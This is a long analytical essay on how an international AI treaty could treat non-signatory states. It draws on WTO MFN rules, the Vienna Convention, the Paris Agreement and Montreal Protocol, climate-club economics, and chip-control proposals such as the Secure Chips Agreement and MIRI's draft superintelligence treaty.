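The WTO's economists projected savings of $127 billion in trade costs worldwide. An earlier estimate by the WTO and the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich economies, was as high as $150 billion a year, according to WTO Plurilaterals' *Services Domestic Regulation*. In the projections, incomes rise for both participants and outsiders, but exports grow strongly only for participants and stay flat for outsiders. The exact amounts deserve some caution because they come from simulations by an organisation that wants more members to sign up. Outsiders would plausibly gain less, however,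 because a country that doesn't improve its own licensing gets easier entry to foreign markets but keeps its red tape at home.

An AI agreement could use the same column. Suppose B promises to decide within 60 days whether a foreign company may sell diagnostic AI to its hospitals. Once the promise is in B's GATS schedule, a company from D can rely on it. But D has few companies that could use it, because the services rules protect foreign sellers and D is mainly interested in AI as a buyer.

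### States outside any umbrella

Many AI promises fall outside trade law, and some states are not WTO members. In both cases, the starting point is Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, under which a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state without its consent. The commentary *Article 34 General rule regarding third States* traces this rule to the sovereignty and independence of states.

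A, B and C can give D a right more easily than they can impose a duty on it. Under Article 35, they can impose a duty only if they intend to do so and D expressly accepts it in writing. They could not, for example, require D's data centres to report their largest customers without that acceptance. Under Article 36, if the parties intend to give a right to D, to a group that includes D, or to all states, D is presumed to agree until it indicates otherwise. D must then meet any conditions attached to the right.

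Whether D gains a right depends on what the parties intended. An article under which "each party shall send every state" its warnings would probably give D a right, but a preamble about AI serving all of humanity probably would not. In its work on the law of treaties, the International Law Commission called intention "of cardinal importance" because it separates a legal right from a mere benefit. If D happens to be safer because B tests its models, D enjoys a benefit but can't complain to B when the tests stop.

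Under Article 37, the parties can revoke a right they have given to an outsider unless it is established that they meant it to be irrevocable without the outsider's consent. A duty that D has accepted is harder to change, because D and the parties must normally all agree. Article 38 also allows for a treaty rule to become binding on outsiders as customary law. This depends on states recognising the rule as custom, so D couldn't count on this happening with a new AI agreement.

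### What state D could claim

Suppose that A, B, C and D all belong to the WTO. The AI treaty contains the three schedules from the earlier example, in which A gives warnings, B tests models before release, and C shares records of its exports of chip-production machines. Suppose the parties have also exchanged four promises that look more like ordinary trade concessions.

| Promise | Would WTO rules carry it to D? | What else D could rely on |
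|---|---|---|
| A removes import duties on B's AI servers | Yes, under the GATT's MFN clause | Nothing needed, but D makes no servers |
| B decides on licences for foreign AI services within 60 days | Yes, if the promise is in B's GATS schedule | Nothing needed |
| C simplifies A's export licences for chip-production machines | In principle, but C could cite its security | An express grant, which C might well refuse |
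| A gives B's hospitals cheap use of a medical AI model | Probably not, because the GATS clause protects foreign sellers | An express grant |
| A warns every party within 24 hours of losing control of a system | No | An express grant |
| B sends the parties its test reports | No | An express grant |
| C sends the parties quarterly export records | No | An express grant |
| B releases no frontier model without independent tests | No, because there is no separate advantage to extend | The added safety reaches D without a clause |

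WTO membership brings D mostly benefits it can't use. A tariff cut does little for a country that doesn't export the products it covers. D most wants the warnings and the medical model, but the trade clauses don't cover them. A government's warning to another government, for example, is not treatment of a product or a service supplier. An AI treaty that relied on WTO rules to extend its benefits to non-signatories would therefore mainly help other exporters.

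Even a broad MFN clause written for AI would entitle D only to equal treatment. It wouldn't make D a party, so D would have no vote when the others revise their schedules each year. The clause would also be hard to apply to scarce goods. If A reserves 10,000 advanced chips for B, it isn't clear whether equal treatment means 10,000 for D, a share in proportion to population, or just a place in the same queue. Negotiators who wanted D to have chips would do better to specify a quantity.

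### A sketch of a clause for an AI treaty

A clause designed for D might read as follows. The wording is invented.

> 1. A party that gives another party a benefit listed in paragraph 2 shall give every eligible state the same benefit, at the same time and on the same terms.
>
> 2. The benefits are warnings of AI incidents, summaries of safety tests, and use of finished models by hospitals and other public services. They do not include chips, chip-making machines, copies of the models, or test details that would help someone cause harm.
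>
> 3. A state becomes eligible by declaring in writing that it will keep shared information confidential, staff a contact point at all hours, and let nobody on its territory release a frontier model without independent safety tests.
>
> 4. A party may withhold a benefit if it considers in good faith that providing it would endanger the party's essential security. It shall tell the eligible state within seven days that it has done so. It may not withhold a warning of immediate danger to life.
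>
> 5. The parties may suspend a state that breaks its declaration. They may end this article with one year's notice.

The first paragraph ties what D receives to what the parties give one another. If C later negotiates warnings within 12 hours, D gets them within 12 hours too. A fixed promise of warnings within 24 hours would not improve in this way, but it would still hold if A stopped warning B and C. Because warnings are urgent, D might reasonably ask for both a guaranteed warning within 24 hours and any faster warning that the parties receive.

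The written declaration replaces the presumption of consent in Article 36, as the Vienna Convention allows. In the sketch, the declaration is a condition of receiving the benefits, so a state that breaks it can lose them. If the parties wanted the testing rule to be a binding duty, they would have to say so and obtain D's express acceptance under Article 35. Either way, the declaration would place very little burden on D but a heavy one on a state planning to build frontier models.

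The security paragraph would be the hardest to negotiate. A might refuse a clause with no security exception, because a warning can reveal a weakness in A's own networks. But if A alone could judge when the exception applied, the clause would oblige it to do very little. The good-faith test is a compromise. A panel could not overrule A's view of its security, but it could examine whether A really held that view or was just punishing D for an unrelated quarrel.

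### The 2026 dispute over MFN itself

In 2026 the principle came under attack at the WTO, where it had seemed most secure. On 23 March the Office of the US Trade Representative, which runs American trade policy, announced a paper on reforming the WTO, timed for a conference of trade ministers in Yaoundé, Cameroon, later that week (USTR 2026).

The United States' *US Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026) argues that unconditional MFN suited a period when governments expected trading partners to open their markets. It says that many large traders have not done so, and that MFN prevents other countries from treating them differently. It suggests making MFN treatment depend on factors such as market openness, fair competition and transparency.

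The paper's historical examples show that conditional treatment is not new. In a 1778 treaty of commerce, the United States promised France MFN treatment, but understood this to mean that if a third country gained a privilege by making a concession, France could have the privilege only by making the same concession. In 1787 John Jay, then the US secretary for foreign affairs, applied this reasoning to a Dutch treaty, writing that if France had obtained a privilege "at a great price", the Dutch could not demand it for nothing. The United States switched to unconditional MFN only in 1923. The GATT has also always had exceptions, including those for free trade areas, which the paper says many members have stretched far beyond their original scope.

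The American paper singles out the ITA as a deal with a "serious free-rider problem", although the United States was one of the original 14 participants and joined the 2015 expansion. The paper doesn't estimate what the free-riding costs, and by 2020 only about 3% of the trade lay outside the agreement. The objection is stronger where a large exporter could stay out, which the 90% condition was meant to prevent.

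The United States would prefer closed plurilateral agreements, in which some WTO members make commitments and keep the benefits to themselves. The WTO already has a few, including one on government procurement. Adding another normally requires every member's consent, so the paper proposes a trial in which a group would apply its agreement for perhaps five years while others watched. The agreement could then enter WTO law if its members accounted for an agreed share of trade. The ITA also required a critical mass, but it extended its benefits to outsiders.

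The paper's proposal on security would matter just as much for AI. Each government would decide for itself whether a measure was necessary for its essential security, and WTO judges could only record that it had invoked the exception. If members accepted this, D could never successfully challenge a state that cited security in refusing to license chip machines.

Europe moved part of the way towards the American position. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, had written in January that MFN risked becoming a "straightjacket". Spisak (2026) reports in *WTO reform after Yaoundé* that officials close to Šefčovič mainly wanted room for more agreements among smaller groups, without undermining the WTO. The trade lawyer Alan Yanovich also took a middle view, arguing in *WTO Most-Favored-Nation Reform May Hold Promise* (2026) that a calibrated loosening of the MFN rule could help revive the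 WTO.

China defended MFN as the foundation of the WTO, though it was somewhat open to flexible agreements among groups of members. It has an obvious interest in the rule, because American talk of unfair competitors is, in Spisak's reading, a thinly veiled reference to China. India defended MFN because it feared that large economies would use small-group agreements to weaken the rule and move rule-making into selective clubs, where developing countries would have less say.

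Other critics objected to American conduct. The Lowy Institute's *US has finally paid its WTO fees* notes that Washington's tariffs, which differ by country for the same products, violated the MFN rule. The advocacy group Third World Network interpreted a remark by US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer about "bespoke trade arrangements" to mean replacing legally binding commitments, including GATT Articles I and II, the two articles that let outsiders benefit from the ITA. These criticisms do not refute the argument about free-riding, but they make it harder to believe that the reform would produce fairer rules.

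Ministers settled none of this at the Yaoundé conference, held from 26 to 30 March. They could not agree on a declaration or even on a plan for further talks. They also allowed a ban on customs duties for electronic transmissions, in place since 1998, to expire.

One of the agreements blocked was the Investment Facilitation for Development Agreement, which is meant to make investment procedures clearer and simpler. The *MC14 Issue guide* (2026) says that supporters tried to bring it into WTO law in 2024 but failed because several developing countries objected. In Yaoundé, 129 members backed it in a joint declaration, and Junio (2026), in *MC14 in Yaoundé*, writes that 165 of the 166 WTO members reportedly favoured incorporating it. One objection was enough to keep it out. Junio doesn't name the objector, but it was presumably India, which had opposed the agreement in 2024 and which Spisak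 says blocked the formal adoption of a separate agreement on e-commerce.

India objected to the investment agreement because of the precedent it would set, even though the agreement would not bind India unless it joined. In the *MC14 Issue guide*, Suddha Chakravartti of the research group CUTS International says that developing countries may lose the effective veto that consensus gives them if they accept such agreements, but that others will accuse them of blocking modernisation if they refuse.

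An AI agreement within the WTO would probably meet the same obstacle. The ITA and the services rules avoided it because members could write their commitments into their existing national schedules. Incident warnings and test reports don't fit in those schedules, so the parties would need either the consent of every WTO member or a separate treaty. The e-commerce agreement shows how the second option might begin. After India blocked its adoption, 66 members agreed to apply it among themselves while still trying to bring it into WTO law.

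## Commitments that each state sets for itself

Under pledge and review, each state writes its own target, reports on its progress and revises the target at fixed intervals. Other governments can criticise the target but can't block it, whereas a single objection kept the investment agreement out of WTO law.

The main precedent is the Paris Agreement on climate change, which governments adopted in December 2015. Some writers want a similar agreement for AI.

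### Why states might prefer to write their own targets

A government usually knows better than foreign negotiators what its companies can manage and what its legislature will accept. If it sets its own target, it can join an agreement without first agreeing with its rivals on how much each should do.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrialised countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions, rather than letting each state set its own commitment, and exempted developing countries, including China. *After Paris* (Perlo, 2025) describes how the exemption turned American politicians against the protocol, which the United States never ratified. Many other countries had not met their targets by the 2012 deadline.

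The Paris Agreement has more than 190 parties, and each is expected to set its own climate target. According to Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement*, this freedom to choose targets probably brought in more countries and reduced deadlock. Poorer countries also had a material reason to join, because the agreement promises them support in carrying out their plans.

Another argument for pledge and review is that targets can rise as knowledge grows. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points to the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. Its parties were too unsure of the science to promise particular measures, so they first committed to research and set binding limits later, in the Montreal Protocol. Similarly, a government that doesn't yet know which tests catch dangerous AI models could promise basic tests now and better ones later.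 But Finke thinks AI moves too fast for governments to begin with research alone. He would limit AI development from the start and leave only the conditions for relaxing those limits to be decided later.

### The Paris cycle and its legal force

Every five years, each party to the Paris Agreement submits a nationally determined contribution, which sets out its climate target and plans. A public registry holds all the contributions. Between submissions, each party regularly reports its emissions and its progress towards the target. Technical experts review the reports, and other governments discuss them.

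The parties also carry out a global stocktake every five years to assess their collective progress. The first took place in 2023, and its results were supposed to inform the contributions due in February 2025. Each new contribution should go further than the last. The next stocktake is due in 2028, according to the National Herald's *World must cut emissions by 18 pc by 2030*.

The legal duties mostly concern procedure. The *2015 Paris Agreement* (Centre for International Law, 2015) states that each party "shall" prepare and communicate contributions, report on them, and pursue domestic measures aimed at achieving them, but the party only "intends to achieve" the target itself. A party therefore breaks the treaty by submitting nothing, but not by missing its target if it took measures aimed at meeting it. Each contribution "will" go beyond the previous one, which is weaker than "shall", and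 the agreement gives nobody the power to reject a contribution that doesn't. An expert committee promotes compliance but must be non-punitive. After three years, a party can leave with a year's notice. The United States has done so twice, and Finke notes that no other country has.

The legal scholar Petra Minnerop thinks critics underrate these contributions. In *Nationally Determined Contributions Post-Global Stocktake*, she classifies them as "prescribed qualified unilateral acts", meaning that a state makes the promise alone but the treaty requires it to make one. This requirement presumably gives a contribution more weight than a minister's speech, though it doesn't oblige the state to meet its target.

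Under Kyoto, the emission targets were themselves binding. Accounts differ on how governments set them. Harvard International Review describes collective negotiation. Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, write that negotiators tried and failed to agree on how to divide the cuts, and that each country eventually chose its own cap, which then went into the protocol. If they are right, Kyoto and Paris differed less in who chose the targets than in whether the targets became binding.

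### Proposals for an AI Paris Agreement

In *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* (Pearls and Irritations, 2026), former Spanish foreign minister Ana Palacio proposes a stricter version of the Paris model. She would keep its voluntary commitments, regular updates and mutual pressure. She also draws on nuclear non-proliferation to argue that governments need testing, limits and verification where they don't trust each other.

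Her agreement would define frontier models and set thresholds for closer scrutiny. It would require incident reports, shared standards for evaluating models, protection against model theft, and rules for using AI in sensitive sectors. Independent testers would examine systems that pose risks to cybersecurity, biological safety, critical infrastructure or military decisions. Technical bodies would regularly review and strengthen these rules, and political bodies could impose consequences on those who ignored their commitments.

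Much of this is no longer pledge and review, because a state does not set a mandatory reporting rule or a common threshold for itself, and the Paris Agreement has no body that can punish a party. Palacio describes the commitments as "evolving" but doesn't say which of them each government would write. This matters because the freedom to choose commitments is supposed to make such an agreement easy to join.

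An article in Harvard International Review is more doubtful about the analogy. Under the Paris Agreement, some governments set targets they can't meet, while others promise too little because they expect no penalty. Governments that are behind on their own targets may also hesitate to criticise others. The United States and China may be less willing to restrain themselves in AI than in climate policy, the article adds, because they see AI as a strategic contest. It finds that most experts who compare the two fields would rather copy the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the science, than the climate treaties. The UN's scientific panel on AI has since taken up part of that role for AI.

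Perlo draws the opposite lesson from climate diplomacy. He calls the Paris Agreement "a meager pact" and wants governments to start working on binding, enforceable AI agreements. His history of the Kyoto Protocol shows how difficult that would be, since the United States did not ratify that binding treaty, largely because a rival country had no emissions target. *Towards A Global AI Governance Framework Through Lessons From The Paris Agreement* (2026) takes a middle position, favouring a hybrid agreement that would take effect in phases and make allowances for developing countries.

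AI companies have tried something similar on a small scale. At the 2024 Seoul AI summit, they pledged to test their models for dangerous behaviour, protect them from theft, and publish their own plans for handling severe risks before the Paris AI summit in February 2025. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025) cites a civil-society tracker that found six firms had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. This is a reasonable start, but publishing a plan is fairly easy when each firm decides what goes into it.

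### What a national AI contribution could contain

In the earlier example, State A hosted the leading AI developers. The contribution below is invented, but it draws on Palacio's list and the reporting duties in the Paris Agreement.

| Subject | What State A might promise | What it would report |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Apply the contribution to every general-purpose model trained in A with more than a stated amount of computing power | A yearly list of those models |
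| Testing | By 2028, have independent testers check each one before release for help with biological weapons and hacking | The share of releases that passed through testing first |
| Incidents | Require laboratories to tell the government within 24 hours if they lose control of a system | The number of incidents and the delay in each report |
| Theft | By 2029, bring every laboratory up to a named security standard | The share of laboratories that passed an outside audit |
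| Sensitive uses | Let electricity grids use frontier models only with a regulator's approval | Approvals and refusals |
| Revision | Publish a stronger contribution every year, or explain why not | The changes since the previous version |

States would revise their commitments every year, rather than every five years as under the Paris Agreement. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so a five-year cycle could leave a target in place long after competitors had caught up with the models it was written for.

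State D, which had nothing to offer in the paired bargains, could also take part as a full party with a vote. It could promise to staff an emergency contact point and report AI failures in its hospitals. If A and the other rich states agreed to support D, as the Paris Agreement requires of developed countries, they could help D's hospitals pay to test the AI systems they buy. A pledge system can therefore include some access as well as restraint.

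As with negotiated schedules, State A might promise no more than its laboratories already do. If independent testers already check nine out of ten new models, a 90% target will look impressive without changing what the laboratories do.

### The record of the Paris Agreement

Governments joined the Paris Agreement readily, but many have been slow to submit the contributions it requires. Carbon Brief's *UNEP: New country climate plans 'barely move needle'* (2025) reports that 95% of countries missed the February 2025 deadline for new contributions. By September, 64 parties had submitted or announced one. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) calculated that 60 of these accounted for 63% of global emissions, so many of the remaining countries were small emitters.

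Parties can also strengthen a target at any time between rounds, but only 13 countries, with less than 1% of global emissions, had updated their 2030 targets. This is discouraging for the idea that targets will rise as knowledge grows.

The targets are also too weak to meet the agreement's goals of keeping warming well below 2°C and pursuing a limit of 1.5°C. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) projected warming of 2.3–2.5°C this century if governments fully carried out their contributions, and 2.8°C under existing policies. The previous year's projection for full implementation was 2.6–2.8°C, but changes in method accounted for 0.1°C of the improvement, and UNEP expected the American withdrawal to cancel another 0.1°C.

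The outlook had worsened by October 2026, when UNEP projected 2.6°C of warming even if governments kept their pledges. Anne Olhoff, a co-author of UNEP's report, attributed the change to the American withdrawal and to upward revisions of past emissions, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century*. The pledges would cut emissions by 11–15% between 2025 and 2035, compared with a 45% cut in UNEP's pathway for exceeding 1.5°C by as little as possible, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026).

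Defenders of the agreement compare its results with what might have happened without it. UNEP says the agreement played a key role in lowering temperature projections and encouraging renewable energy, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). Down To Earth's *Global emissions curve is bending downward — but too slowly, finds UN report* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the UN's climate secretariat saw the first real sign of global emissions turning downwards. But cheaper solar panels would have reduced emissions anyway, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the pledges.

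It is equally hard to say whether negotiated targets would have done better. *The Paradox of Pledging*, from the sustainable development think tank IISD, found no systematic studies of whether treaties that let states choose their own targets are more or less ambitious than treaties that don't.

### An experiment on common and individual commitments

Schmidt and Ockenfels studied the question in a laboratory in Munich in 2018, with 500 participants. They put people in anonymous groups of four and gave each person money, part of which they could invest in a group project. The instructions did not mention climate change.

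In the main experiment, the players had different amounts of money and gained different amounts from the project. Each unit invested returned 2.2 units to the group in total, with every member receiving between 0.4 and 0.8. Investing therefore benefited the group, but the investor always got back less from each unit than they put in. A state that exercises restraint on AI can be in the same position.

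Before investing, the players chose whether to join a negotiation. Those who joined exchanged proposals for three minutes and then decided what to commit to. Schmidt and Ockenfels compared three kinds of negotiation, and each person took part in only one. In some sessions players had to invest at least what they had promised, and in others they could break their promises freely. The figures below are average investments as a percentage of the level that was best for the group.

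| What the players negotiated | Climate counterpart | Binding promises | Non-binding promises | Binding promises, identical players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each player's own commitment | Paris | 45% | 34% | 41% |
| A list of individual amounts that all negotiators had to accept | What Kyoto's negotiators attempted | 48% | 34% | 58% |
| One minimum for everyone, set by the lowest proposal | A uniform carbon price | 83% | 52% | 57% |

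The common minimum worked so well because it made each offer conditional on the others. For example, if a player gets back 0.4 units for every unit the group invests, she gets back 4 units when she raises only her own commitment by 10. If all four players have joined and she raises the minimum by 10, the group invests 40 more, and she gets back 16 for the 10 she puts in. Her commitment also can't exceed her own proposal.

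These results weaken the main argument for self-chosen targets, which is that the freedom to choose attracts more participants. When promises were binding, nearly the same share of players joined the talks on individual commitments (83%) as joined the talks on a common minimum (82%).

These results also matter for the negotiated schedules in a trade-style treaty, which resemble the list of individual amounts because each party owes something different. Players agreed on such a list in only 43% of negotiations, but when they did, their commitments averaged 87% of the best level. The list did as well as the common minimum when all the players were identical and an equal split was the obvious answer, but states that build frontier AI are very different from states that only buy it.

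However, the experiment only loosely resembles trade talks. The players had to agree on the whole list at once, and any negotiator could veto it, whereas the countries that negotiated the GATT could reach agreements with one partner at a time. The project also paid everyone, so the players had no chips or test reports to offer one another. The experiment is therefore better evidence about restraint than about access.

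Schmidt and Ockenfels caution that their result may not apply to real negotiations, and that the number of parties could change it. Most of their participants were in their twenties, earned about €20 on average, and did not have to answer to a legislature. If 192 countries adopted the lowest proposal as their common rule, the least willing government would limit what every country commits to. For climate policy, the two economists therefore suggest starting with a small group of large economies.

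For AI, a further limit is that every player's promise was an amount of the same thing.

### Comparing promises that have no common unit

UNEP can calculate how far climate pledges fall short because it can convert them into tonnes of greenhouse gas. Emissions also helped determine when the Paris Agreement took effect, since at least 55 parties that together produced at least 55% of the world total had to join first.

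Suppose State A limits the computing power its laboratories can use to train a model, State B requires models to be tested before release, and State C reports who buys its chip-production machines. Nobody can add these promises together, so a stocktake of AI commitments could list them but couldn't calculate how far they fall short of a common goal or determine whether State C had done its fair share.

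The documents governments have already written vary just as widely. The survey for the World Internet Conference covers ethics principles from Saudi Arabia, practical guidance for companies and researchers from Singapore, and a safety governance framework from China.

Even one state's progress would be hard to measure. A country that lowers its emissions target from 100 million tonnes to 80 million has clearly promised more. But if a state keeps the same computing limit for three years, its promise may become weaker. Finke points out that better data and algorithms would allow AI to keep improving under such a limit, so models that stayed within it could become more dangerous.

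Self-chosen pledges and negotiated schedules both lack a common unit for comparing commitments. In a negotiation, each government decides before signing whether the others' promises justify its own. Governments that choose their own pledges don't have to make that judgement in advance, so reviewers make it after the pledges are submitted.

### Templates, minimum commitments and expert review

A common template would at least make the contributions easier to compare. Every state would specify which models its contribution covers, what tests it requires, and how it measures progress. An AI stocktake could then report a separate overall figure for each subject, such as the share of the year's frontier models that had independent tests before release. These figures still wouldn't show whether state A's strict testing made up for its poor incident reporting.

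Governments might also take years to agree on the template. The parties to the climate talks had the advantage of a common unit, but C2ES (2024), an American climate think tank, noted that they had not agreed on guidance about the features of national contributions nearly a decade after being asked to draft it.

The treaty could instead set a minimum for everyone and let each state add its own promises. For example, every party might have to require independent tests before the release of a frontier model. This would bring the design closer to the most successful one in the experiment and assure A's laboratories that their rivals in B faced the same rule. But wording that every government could accept might be very weak. The same rule would also burden A heavily and D not at all. Schmidt and Ockenfels suggest that a proportional rule, such as payments into a fund in proportion to national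 income, may suit some problems better. Parties to an AI treaty could similarly pay for shared testing in proportion to the computing power on their territory, although this would even out only the cost of testing, not the burden of delaying a release.

Expert reviewers could compare commitments that can't be compared by formula. Under the Paris Agreement, they check whether a party's reports follow the rules, examine how it is carrying out its contribution, and identify areas for improvement. The treaty doesn't require them to judge whether the target was ambitious enough. An AI panel would have to go further and judge, for example, whether one state's computing limit did more to reduce the danger than another's tests. Its members might disagree about how large the danger is, as leading researchers do. Perlo contrasts Yoshua Bengio, who thinks AI could threaten humanity's existence, with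 Yann LeCun, who called such claims "complete B.S."

The panel would also need information about unreleased models and laboratory security, which governments may refuse to share. The Paris Agreement avoids that conflict by requiring its reporting system to be non-intrusive. Palacio's political bodies could penalise a state that refused to cooperate or ignored its promises. But if states still set their own targets, the threat of a penalty would give them a reason to choose easier ones.

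## Benefits reserved for members

Governments that set their own AI targets risk little by setting them low. An agreement could instead reserve access to chips, models or markets for states that accept its limits, so that a state would lose something valuable by staying out.

Suppose another state, E, has cheap electricity and wants to build a frontier laboratory. If State A sells chips to everyone, E can buy them and free-ride on other states' caution. If A sells only to states that require safety tests, E must choose between delaying each model by a few weeks and having no advanced chips. Most governments would probably accept the delay.

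Chips suit this purpose better than most benefits. They become outdated within a few years, so E can't stockpile them, leave the agreement and keep competing. Refusing to sell them also helps even if it doesn't persuade E to join, because E can't train a dangerous model on chips it doesn't have. A tariff on E's steel would pressure its government but wouldn't limit its ability to train the model. A's own laboratories may also accept tests more readily if untested rivals can't buy the same hardware.

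### Precedents from ozone policy and government contracts

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the most encouraging precedent. Article 4 required parties to stop importing the main chemicals from non-parties from 1990 and to stop exporting to them from 1993. It also provided for import bans on products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out would therefore lose suppliers and customers, and its losses would grow as more countries joined. The parties could exempt a non-party if they determined that it fully complied with the protocol's limits.

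Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), gives much of the credit to its restrictions on trade with non-members. But developing countries also had ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund to pay their costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, so it is hard to separate the effect of the trade restrictions from that of the money. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes, which made compliance fairly cheap, whereas an AI laboratory barred from training a larger model has no obvious substitute for it.

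The WTO's Agreement on Government Procurement also combines separate national commitments with members-only benefits, but it has been less successful at attracting members. Its parties let each other's companies compete for public contracts. Each party lists in its own schedule the ministries and agencies whose contracts it will open, and the contract values above which the rules apply. The parties can keep these benefits to themselves because the main WTO treaties leave government purchasing out of their equal-treatment rules.

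The WTO's Agreement on Government Procurement covers fewer than a third of WTO members, although its first version took effect in 1981. China applied to join in 2007 and was still negotiating more than fifteen years later. If a government stays out, its companies lose some foreign contracts, but it can keep reserving its own contracts for them. Many governments evidently prefer this.

### The size of the penalty

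William Nordhaus's *Climate Clubs* (2015) examines how large the penalty for staying out of a club has to be. In his model, members adopt a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of how much carbon went into a product. Nordhaus wanted the tariff to encourage countries to join, and a uniform rate is much easier to apply than one based on emissions.

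He divided the world into 15 regions and tested carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton with tariffs from zero to 10%. Each region compared the cost of cutting emissions with the cost of facing the tariff. He looked for stable clubs, in which no group of regions would gain by joining or leaving.

With no tariff, the only stable outcome was minimal emission cuts. At a carbon price of $25, a tariff of a few per cent was enough to get nearly every region to join. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not get every region to join, because for many regions the tariff cost less than the emission cuts.

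For AI, this suggests that exclusion can support modest limits more easily than severe ones. The loss of chips might persuade E to require a few weeks of testing but might not be enough to make it give up frontier AI altogether, especially if E wanted the chips mainly to build it.

The comparison with tariffs also has a weakness. A small tariff can benefit the country that charges it, since foreign sellers often lower their prices to absorb some of the cost. But if A refuses to sell chips, its own companies lose revenue and have a reason to lobby for exceptions. Nordhaus also assumes that non-members won't retaliate, but a state that loses its chip supply might stop exporting the minerals chipmakers need.

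### Certifying states

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) apply a similar idea to AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify states, not companies or individual models. The scheme would work roughly as follows:

1. Governments agree on minimum standards for overseeing AI.
2. Each government writes the standards into its own law and enforces them on its companies.
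3. The organisation checks the government's oversight and certifies the state if it meets the standards.
4. Certified states refuse imports from uncertified states if AI played a part in making the goods.
5. They can also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs for AI to uncertified states.

Certification could require states to apply both trade rules. A state that kept selling chips to uncertified buyers would then risk losing its certificate, which would discourage members from quietly trading with outsiders.

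Similarly, the International Civil Aviation Organization audits how governments oversee their airlines, and other governments can restrict flights from a state whose oversight is poor. The organization doesn't have to inspect every aircraft. An AI body could likewise stay fairly small, and laboratories could show their secrets to a national regulator without handing them to foreign officials. But a certificate would be only as reliable as the regulator behind it.

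The import rule looks difficult to apply, because a customs officer can count chips in a crate but can't see whether an engineer used an AI model to design a car. As more companies use AI, banning goods made with it would come close to banning all trade with uncertified states. That would be a very strong incentive to join, but members would pay much of the cost. The export rule is narrower and probably more practical.

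### The secure chips agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) relies on export rules alone. Its model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which allows exports of nuclear material only to states that accept safeguards monitored by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, an International AI Agency would develop standards for frontier AI and check whether states follow them. Participating states would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that passed. A state that failed could start following the standards and apply again. The same condition could apply within countries, so a company that refused oversight couldn't accumulate enough chips for a frontier model.

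He would build the scheme gradually from existing American export controls:

- Each advanced chip gets a unique identity, and companies report transfers to a registry. Reports from six companies would be enough to start: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
- Suppliers then document who holds each chip, and auditors make random checks for diverted ones.
- Manufacturers add security features to the chips, such as location checks or limits on connecting them to one another.
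- Finally, participants withhold advanced chips from states outside the International AI Agency's system.

The last step turns an export control into an incentive to accept safety rules. Before that step, the scheme would mainly help governments enforce their existing restrictions.

Belfield expects states to join partly because they fear unsafe models built elsewhere, and partly because they don't want a "compute haven" to undercut their companies, as a tax haven undercuts tax collectors. He estimates that the rules would cover less than 1% of high-end chips and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, so few buyers would notice them.

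He thinks an agency made up of American allies is more likely than one that includes China. Leaving China out would limit what the agreement could achieve, since China is the main rival of the United States in frontier AI. But the controls in force when he wrote already denied China the most advanced chips, regardless of what it did about safety. Under his proposed agreement, China could at least regain access by meeting verifiable conditions.

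### A halt backed by chip controls

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much stricter treaty, drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation. The treaty aims to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to do so safely.

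They want every country to take part eventually because a partial halt wouldn't last. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next closest developer might take a couple of years.

The draft applies the same limits to all parties. It measures training in floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps a computer performs) and computing capacity by comparison with Nvidia's H100 chip.

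| Activity | Rule for every party |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Advance report, approved methods only, and written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited, apart from authorised exceptions such as medical technology |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Prohibited |
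| Owning a group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s | Only in a declared facility open to monitoring |

These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Companies could keep running existing models under supervision, but they couldn't train new ones on that scale.

The limit on chips supports the limits on training. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with a small, undeclared set of chips could therefore reach the level that requires permission, but reaching the prohibited level would be impractical.

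Parties would have 120 days to move larger groups of chips into declared facilities and submit a register of them, which they would update at least every 90 days. Inspectors could use cameras, power measurements and records of what the chips were doing. If they couldn't verify that the chips were doing only permitted work, the owner would have to switch them off. Other inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre.

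Members would have the right to own and make AI chips under this supervision. Chip sales between parties would normally go ahead once the coalition's technical body had recorded and authorised them, but sales to non-parties would normally be refused. Chip-making machines are more sensitive because a state could join, build factories and then withdraw. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would have to approve every transfer of these machines, even between parties.

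Non-parties could still rent monitored chips in member states over the internet, so State D's hospitals could use a supervised AI service without D joining. Scher and colleagues say the coalition could cut off this access too, along with access to finished models, which would put more pressure on D.

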